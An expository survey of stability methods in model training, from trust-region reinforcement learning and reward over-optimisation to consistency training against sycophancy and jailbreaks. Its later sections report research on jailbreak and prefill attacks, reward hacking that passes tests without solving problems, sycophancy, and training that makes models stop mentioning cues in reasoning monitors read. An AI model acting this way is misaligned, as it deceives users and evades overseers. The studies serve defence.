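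The rescaling argument is also weaker here. Fine-tuning with a method like AdamW moves large and small weights by similar amounts, so it would disturb the pair (10, 0.1) far more than (1, 1), even though both compute the same function. Ordinary sharpness measures a real weakness in that case. When weights are rounded to 4 bits, however, the errors usually grow with the size of the weights, so adaptive sharpness may be the better guide.

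## Limiting how far reinforcement learning moves a model

Starting from a flat minimum reduces the damage when later training moves a model's weights. Another approach is to limit the movement itself. This matters throughout reinforcement learning because a policy learns from its own attempts, and every update makes those attempts less relevant. Suppose a walking robot has practised for 2,000 steps and recorded which actions worked in the positions it reached. After a large update, the new policy may take the robot into positions that the record barely covers and make it fall.

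The stability principle is that one update should not change a policy so much that data gathered under the old policy become unreliable for evaluating the new one. A policy that never changes would satisfy this, so the aim is to allow as much change as the data can support.

### TRPO and the trust region

Let π(a|s) be the probability that a policy gives to action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better an action turns out than the old policy's average in that state. A training program can estimate the benefit of a new policy π from old data:

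L(π) = average over the old data of (π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s, a)

The ratio corrects for how often the new policy would choose each recorded action, but not for the states, which still come from the old policy. The estimate therefore gets worse as the two policies differ more.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on this error. Let η be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Then

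η(π) ≥ η(π_old) + L(π)/(1 − γ) − C · max over s of KL(π_old ‖ π),

where C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)². When the two policies are identical, the right-hand side equals η(π_old). An update that maximises it therefore cannot make the policy worse, provided the advantages are exact.

This guarantee allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, C is 39,600. A KL divergence of 0.01 in a single state would then cost 396, although the estimated gain can never exceed 100. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint whose level δ the engineer chooses. They also replaced the maximum over states with an average, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical:

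maximise L(π) subject to: average over s of KL(π_old ‖ π) ≤ δ

The policies that meet the constraint form the trust region, which gives trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) its name. Averaging the change over states can hide a large change in a rarely visited state, but in the TRPO experiments it worked about as well as using the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that the averaged version still limits how much worse an update can make the policy, though this is weaker than a guarantee of improvement.

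### PPO and GRPO

TRPO has to estimate how the KL divergence curves as the weights change, which takes many extra computations per update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to avoid this. Write r for the ratio π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) of a recorded action. PPO maximises the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

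For an action with an advantage of 1, the term grows with r up to 1.2 and then stays at 1.2, so making the action even more likely doesn't increase it further. For an action with an advantage of −1, lowering r below 0.8 doesn't increase the term. If r has moved the wrong way for that action, for example to 1.5, the term is −1.5 and its gradient still pushes r down.

In PPO's clipped objective, the term for an action becomes constant once its probability ratio passes the clip range in the direction the advantage favours. Its gradient then stops pushing the ratio further, but doesn't pull the policy back the way a KL penalty would. The ratio can still move further out, because all actions share the same weights and updates for other actions can change it.

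Schulman and colleagues tested several versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty with an adjustable weight averaged 0.74, and the best with a fixed weight averaged 0.72. Using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because the trained policy scored far below the random policy on one task.

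PPO normally trains a second network to estimate advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant for language models that needs less memory, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped ratio to every token. Because all tokens in an answer receive the same advantage, GRPO also discourages the sound steps in a wrong solution.

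### What a ratio leaves out

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any point. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio r of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of change in this setting, and that total variation is better. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, or equivalently half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token it drew, so it relies on a single noisy sample of that average.

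Consider two tokens, with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2:

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 19 points | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.09 points | 0.0007 |

The KL divergences here treat all other tokens as one alternative. The first change has a KL divergence about 270 times larger than the second, yet it stays inside the range. The second is far outside the range, so PPO stops rewarding it even though the distribution has barely changed.

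### Does PPO keep to a trust region?

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured how far PPO moves a policy between updates on simulated robots. The largest ratio of new to old action probabilities repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit of 1 + ε. One reason is that every ratio starts at 1, so the first step on each batch is the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. The average KL divergence between the old and new policies nevertheless stayed below the limit used for TRPO.

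Engstrom and colleagues also asked where PPO's high scores come from. The standard PPO program contains nine additions that the original paper barely describes or leaves out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained both methods with and without such additions, and also trained PPO with the additions but no clipping. The table gives average rewards.

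| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The additions improved both methods on every task, usually by more than the difference between PPO and TRPO. The last row shows that good results were possible without clipping, though clipping seems to have helped on Walker2d. This does not show that a policy can safely move any distance, because Engstrom and colleagues tuned each version separately, and on Walker2d the best learning rate without clipping was less than a fifth of the rate for standard PPO. The smaller steps probably prevented much of the movement that clipping was supposed to prevent.

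*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also shows PPO's dependence on step size. On a simulated running robot, one brief jump in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while two other algorithms with similar scores, SAC and TD3, remained stable.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Many small updates, each inside a trust region, can still take a model very far from where it began. This is a separate problem when the reward is unreliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains to score well with the reward model. Its predictions are most reliable on text like the text people compared. Engineers therefore add a penalty that ties the policy to a fixed reference model, usually the model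 as it was before reinforcement learning:

maximise E[R] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(R/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of 1% and a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. Its new probability is 2.7% at λ = 1, 6.9% at λ = 0.5 and 99.6% at λ = 0.1. If the reward model overrates that answer, a small penalty weight does almost nothing to keep the policy from choosing it.

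### Over-optimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains too long against an imperfect reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in their place. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then trained policies against a proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the large model's "gold" score.

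The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β as constants fitted to each proxy, the gold scores followed

- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and
- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, an inference procedure that draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy five times larger reached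 its peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence.

At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the weight of the KL penalty, although penalised policies had higher proxy scores. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, which early stopping could also have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs.

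The amount of optimisation that a given KL divergence represents also depends on the method, so no single KL limit is safe for all methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour with little increase in KL.

The gold model is not a person and has the same architecture as the proxies, so the exact curves may not carry over to human judgement. The rise and fall also appears in other settings, though. Using GPT-4 as the judge, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

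### When reward errors have heavy tails

Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would keep rising with the proxy's score if the proxy's error were independent of true quality and followed a bell curve. The gold score falls instead, so the error must be of some other kind. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely for one such kind of error.

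A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability that a reward X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. If only the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, such policies may be no better than the reference model.

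The proof gives a probability of c/x to answers with rewards above x, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Take c = 10, and compare a heavy tail, P(X > x) = 1/x², with an exponential one, P(X > x) = e^(−x):

| Threshold x | Probability given to answers above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

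With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward for an ever smaller penalty by exploiting the reward less often but more extremely, whereas with the exponential tail the penalty does not go away.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight shrinks towards zero, provided that error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. They find the same split between heavy and light tails for a method that keeps only answers above a high reward threshold, so the weakness is not specific to KL divergence.

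The theorem about bad policies proves that they exist, not that training finds them. It also assumes that rewards can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply when the reward is capped. To see whether real reward models have the heavy tails the theorem requires, Kwa and colleagues examined two, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored very highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so this strategy would not lead to catastrophic failure with Starling. They examined only two models, and others could have heavier tails.

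### Getting the gradient of the penalty right

There are too many possible answers to compute KL(π ‖ π_ref) exactly, so programs estimate it from the tokens a policy samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. With q = π_ref/π for a sampled token, K1 is −log q and K3 is q − 1 − log q. Both have the correct average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

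An estimate with the correct average can still give an incorrect gradient, and training behaves very differently depending on which estimate is used and where it is placed. An engineer can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that reinforcement learning makes heavily penalised answers less likely, or add it directly to the loss, where the training software treats the sampled tokens as fixed.

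For example, suppose there are only two tokens. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives the first 0.8. K1 is 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second, while K3 is 0.10 and 0.58. Both average 0.19, the true divergence. The correct slope with respect to the first token's probability is positive (1.39), so training should push that probability back down. The table shows each combination's average slope in this example and what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models.

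| Estimator and place | Slope in the example | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | full or partial collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.88 | stable |

Putting the K1 estimate of the KL divergence in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here, so the penalty drives the policy away from the reference model. GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which pushes the policy in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Shah and colleagues show that this term minimises the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, token by token.

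When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on mathematics problems with K1 in the reward, Qwen's scores were a relative 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions than with the formula GRPO uses. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Only two of the four formulas act as regularisers, although all four look like interchangeable ways to write the same one.

Many recent recipes leave out the reference penalty. Qi and colleagues, for example, train language models on mathematics without it. A program can check the final answer against the known solution, so the reward is bounded and contains less error for a penalty to guard against. In the runs of Shah and colleagues, smaller penalty weights tended to give better scores when the policy trained on its own fresh answers. The penalty helped more when a fast training system used answers from older versions of the policy. Some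 of those runs became unstable without the penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept them stable.

### When training and sampling software disagree

All these formulas assume we know the probabilities with which the policy generated its answers. In practice, a fast program generates the text and another computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, they give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers and order their sums differently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes cases in which one program rounds an intermediate result to 16 bits while the other keeps 32 bits until the next step. According to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the difference in a token's probability is small on average but can reach 1.0 for a few tokens, which means that one program gives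 the token a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.

The usual GRPO ratio divides the new policy's probability by the old policy's, both computed by the training software, so it can equal 1 even when the sampling software used a very different probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting data as nominally from the current policy but actually from another.

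*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the problem to the number format. The standard BF16 format covers a huge range of sizes but keeps few digits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format also uses 16 bits but keeps more digits, so its next number after 1 is about 1.00098. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

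For a clean test, the team selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Correcting each token's gradient for the mismatch raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but the runs still collapsed. A correction based on the whole answer was stable and reached 95%, but training was slow because the correction multiplies many ratios and their product varies widely. With FP16, training reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

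The whole-answer correction also scored 34% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 39% for FP16. The correction trains the weights to work well in the training software, but users get answers from the sampling software. FP16 reduces the difference between the two, but it cannot represent numbers above about 65,000, which may cause trouble in very large models. Engineers also want to use even fewer bits to save time. *FP8-RL* (2026), on training with 8-bit numbers, lists further remedies, including one for models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. It records which subnetworks the sampling software used for each token and uses the same ones in training.

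### Limits on whole answers and on probability moved

A reward for an answer concerns the whole text, so one alternative is to limit the change in the whole text. Zheng and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as group sequence policy optimisation, or GSPO. For an answer of T tokens, it replaces the separate ratios with their geometric mean,

s = (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T)^(1/T),

and clips s once per answer. In a 100-token answer where every ratio is 1.05, s is 1.05 although the answer as a whole has become about 130 times more likely. If one token has a ratio of 10 and the rest are unchanged, s is only 1.02. GSPO therefore ignores isolated jumps that would trigger GRPO's clip, but it also misses isolated jumps that do harm.

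In the BF16 test, GSPO stayed stable for longer than GRPO with the token correction. Clipping alone may explain this, which would be a simpler reason than GSPO's derivation suggests. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed s as a weight on the gradient and kept only the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO often needs tight limits, which slow learning, and that it obscures which tokens deserve credit. Newer methods use units between tokens and whole sequences, such as parts of sentences in *SSPO* (2025) and segments of reasoning in *HISPO* (2026).

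Qi and colleagues proposed divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) to address the weakness of ratios. It blocks an update when the policy is already moving away from the old one and the divergence between them exceeds a threshold δ. Computing the full divergence over the vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, |π_old − π|, where π_old comes from the sampling software.

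On the same 1,460 problems, methods without a trust region collapsed even at very small learning rates, while DPPO solved nearly all of them. To find the cause, Qi and colleagues took an unstable method and blocked only those updates in which a token from a below-average answer had lost more than 50 percentage points of probability. These updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, but blocking them stabilised training. Training still collapsed when the threshold was raised to 80 points, or when the drop was measured from the training software's probabilities.

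This experiment supports measuring the limit from the sampling software's probabilities, but it is weak evidence against using ratios. A token that loses more than 50 percentage points of probability always has a ratio below 0.5, so a PPO clip at 0.8 would have blocked the same updates if it had used the sampling probabilities. The 50-point rule allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, and training remained stable.

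There is better evidence that ratios limit learning from rare tokens. When Qi and colleagues removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-weight model learned considerably faster than with GRPO. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and with only the lower limit removed, the model learned fast at first, but then its answers lost their variety and its performance fell. In larger tests, on models of up to 30 billion weights, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on competition mathematics. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens did about as well as the simpler version.

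DPPO still has some of PPO's weaknesses. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO's rule sets a gradient to zero only after the policy has left the permitted region, and a zero gradient can't pull the policy back. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using the same threshold at every position in an answer.

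The original guarantee is also far from achievable in practice. Qi and colleagues prove a version of TRPO's bound for language models in which the possible error grows with roughly the square of the answer's length. For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, keeping that error below 0.1 would require that no next-token distribution shift by more than about 0.02 percentage points of probability.

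## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning compares two versions of a model on the same prompt. Researchers can also compare one model's behaviour on two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. For example, a user might ask for the sum of 2 and 2 and add that they would prefer the answer 5. The stability principle is that the model should answer as it would have without the cue. Training a model to do this is a form of consistency training.

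Sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks are two well-known violations of the principle. In sycophancy, the user's opinion sways the model's answer. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with extra text, such as a role-play, so that the model fulfils a request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases the model behaves well on the clean prompt, which lacks the extra text, but badly on the wrapped prompt, which includes it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two losses that use the model's behaviour on the clean prompt to correct its behaviour on the wrapped one.

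### Copying the clean answer

James Chua and colleagues introduced the first of these losses in 2024 as bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. It works as follows:

1. The current model answers the clean prompt. Call its answer y.
2. The engineer adds a cue to make the wrapped prompt.
3. Supervised fine-tuning makes y more probable as an answer to the wrapped prompt, with the loss −log π(y | wrapped prompt).

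The model generates its own targets, so nobody has to write correct answers. The targets stay fixed during training and differ from question to question, so a model that always gave the same answer would have a high loss.

BCT copies the model's mistakes too. Suppose a model answers a clean question correctly 90% of the time, but a misleading hint lowers this to 40%. If p is the probability of a correct answer to the wrapped prompt, the average loss over many sampled targets is

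−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p).

The loss is 0.88 at p = 0.4, falls to its minimum of 0.33 at p = 0.9, and rises to 0.47 at p = 0.99. It therefore penalises a model that becomes more accurate than it was on the clean prompt.

### Matching internal activations

In a language model, each layer adds its output for a token to a list of numbers called the residual stream. These numbers, the activations, depend on the token and all the text before it, so the words of a question have different activations when a user's opinion comes first.

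Irpan and colleagues first tested whether removing this difference would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean multiple-choice question and recorded its activations at every layer and token. They then ran it on the wrapped version, which included a user's wrong suggestion, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones. The patched model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. When they patched only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

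The 86% figure is close to the best possible for this model. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the clean questions correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested option about 13% of the time without any influence from the user.

Patching is impractical in normal use because it needs a clean version of every prompt. Activation consistency training, or ACT, instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is

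average over t and l of ‖h_θ(t, l, wrapped) − h₀(t, l, clean)‖²,

where t is a token position and l a layer. The activations h_θ come from the model in training, and h₀ from the model before training. Because h₀ is fixed, training cannot lower the loss by making the activations the same for every prompt. ACT uses no answers at all, only prompts.

In early experiments, applying this loss at every token position made training diverge. The two prompts have different lengths, and the words of the added cue have no counterparts in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues therefore apply the loss only to the longest identical stretch of text at the end of both prompts. This stretch contains the whole question if the user's opinion comes first, but may contain only the token that closes the prompt if a jailbreak adds text at the end. ACT still made such jailbreaks less successful, though the restriction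 makes it less effective against them.

### Results on sycophancy

The training questions came from several multiple-choice tests, with a user's preference for a wrong answer added to each. The test questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered when the user made no suggestion.

| Model | Avoids suggestion, before | ACT | BCT | MMLU, before | ACT | BCT |
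|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

BCT and ACT both improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points, with little effect on accuracy. ACT fell well short of the 86% that patching achieved on Gemma 2 2B, so training removed only part of the difference that mattered in the patching test. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and only BCT clearly improved it.

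Irpan and colleagues also argue that training on the current model's answers prevents two kinds of staleness. Old training data may follow guidelines the developer has since changed, and may come from a weaker model. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

### Results on jailbreaks

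For jailbreaks, they kept only harmful requests that the model refused in their clean form but fulfilled when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. On the ClearHarm test set, BCT cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it to 52.2%. The table averages results over two sets of attacks and over two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

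| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% | 85.1% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the clean answer relative to the answer the model gave to the wrapped prompt. It performed much like BCT here. Training on answers from the previous Gemini model stopped somewhat fewer attacks but left the model considerably more helpful, so these results support the argument for fresh data less clearly than the sycophancy results do.

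BCT's helpfulness may be lower because every target in its training set is a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have a very low loss. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to prevent this, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They also found BCT settings that improved safety less but also reduced helpfulness less. The harmless test requests are deliberately misleading and number only 191, so 75.5% is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse ordinary users.

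The two losses seem to change a model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, while ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore give the same answer to both prompts without processing them in the same way.

### Extending the loss to attention and MLP layers

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention decides how much information each token takes from every earlier token, and a small network called an MLP then processes the result. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, add a loss for each part:

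- Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the shares of attention that a token gives to earlier tokens in the clean and wrapped prompts. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions P and Q. Unlike the KL divergence, this never exceeds log 2.
- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLP, using one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The MLP's own weights stay frozen, so training can lower this loss only by changing what attention passes to the MLP.

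They measured sycophancy by how much a user's hint raised the probability of the suggested answer. The table shows how much of this effect remained for kinds of hint not used in training, averaged over five models. It also shows how often the models agreed with users in a separate opinion test, where 50% means no sycophancy.

| Method | Effect of hint remaining | Agreement with user's opinions |
|---|---|---|
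| None | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 84% |
| AttCT | 2% | 84% |

ACT and AttCT almost eliminated the effect of hints in multiple-choice questions, but the models still agreed with users' opinions most of the time. Average agreement was lower with BCT, mainly because it fell from 92% to 46% in Gemma 3 27B. In the other four models it fell by only about two points on average. A low score on one set of cues is therefore weak evidence that a model is no longer sycophantic in general.

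BCT also did far worse on hints in Gautam and colleagues' experiments than in those of Irpan and colleagues, where it matched ACT. Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, while Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights directly and searched for the best learning rate for each method. These differences may explain the gap, but neither study tests that.

The internal losses measure nothing useful for some failures, such as prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. A language model's activations at each position don't depend on later words. The supplied words come after the prompt, so the activations on the prompt are the same with or without the attack, and a loss that compares them is zero before training starts. BCT instead compares what the model writes next, and it reduced the extra compliance caused by the attack from 52%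 to zero in one model and from 36% to zero in another.

A similar problem arises in long conversations. When a user rejected every answer for 20 turns, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's final replies to everyday requests contained strong expressions of distress. BCT reduced this share to zero, but the three internal losses raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the conversation had no counterpart for these losses to match.

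Another extension varies the prompt's tokenization but not its text. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) trained models to behave consistently across tokenizations. This made the models harder to attack by retokenizing prompts but somewhat reduced their benchmark accuracy.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

BCT can also remove the evidence that a cue influenced an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a sycophantic model may mention there that the user suggested option B, which helps anyone monitoring it. The clean prompt contains no suggestion, so the clean answer never mentions one, and BCT therefore penalises the mention as well as the change of answer.

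*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. When the cue switched a model to the suggested answer, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT than before, including for kinds of cue they had not seen in training.

Their alternative, rate matching, requires only that the suggested answer be equally common with and without the cue. It uses reinforcement learning with the reward

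−(p − p_ref) · (T − p),

where p is the share of sampled responses to the wrapped prompt that choose the suggested answer, and p_ref is that share for the clean prompt. T is 1 if a particular response chooses the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 40% and p_ref is 5%, a response that follows the suggestion earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns 0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reasoning can mention the cue or not without directly affecting the reward.

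BCT reduced sycophancy more than rate matching did on the kind of cue used in training. On other kinds, the two methods did equally well on Llama, and rate matching did better on GPT-OSS, where BCT brought no average improvement. Rate matching significantly reduced mentions of the training cue for GPT-OSS, but it did not significantly reduce mentions of any unfamiliar kind of cue. Its reward can still discourage mentions indirectly if responses that mention the cue also tend to follow it. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each version of each question.

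### Consistency training on models that already misbehave

All these methods treat the clean answer as the standard, which is reasonable only if that answer is good. The experiments of Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, show what happens when it is not. Their 108 misbehaving models came from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Each had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, for example writing code that passes the listed tests without solving the problem.
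- Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful answers on other subjects.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience.
- Sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. About 20 training examples were enough to produce this, even though the user was right in all of them.

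They then applied BCT, ACT and five methods that generate new training answers. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate model picks the best. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with at least one produced in another format. In self-refinement, the model revises its own draft, and in self-rewarding, it scores its answer and trains on both.

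Africa and Mani count 602 runs, but that total includes only 80 of the 160 BCT and ACT runs listed in their tables. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion weights. The last row is a control, self-training, which fine-tunes a model on one answer it generated for each prompt, with no scoring or selection.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
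|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

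With ACT, reward hacking fell in all 20 runs, but sycophancy fell in only two. BCT's effect on sycophancy was less consistent, with decreases in seven of 20 runs, which could be due to chance.

The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models rather than better behaviour. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its general ability may also be unable to carry out a reward hack, which could explain some of the 55-point reduction. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse, so neither loss inevitably causes it.

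### Selection or a shift in the training data

Self-confidence and diverse decoding are forms of best-of-n sampling. Africa and Mani prove when such selection can make a fault more common. If higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to show the fault as lower-scoring ones, the fault rate of the highest-scoring of k independent answers never falls as k grows. If higher-scoring answers are no more likely to show the fault, that rate never rises as k grows. Both results follow because the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single random score.

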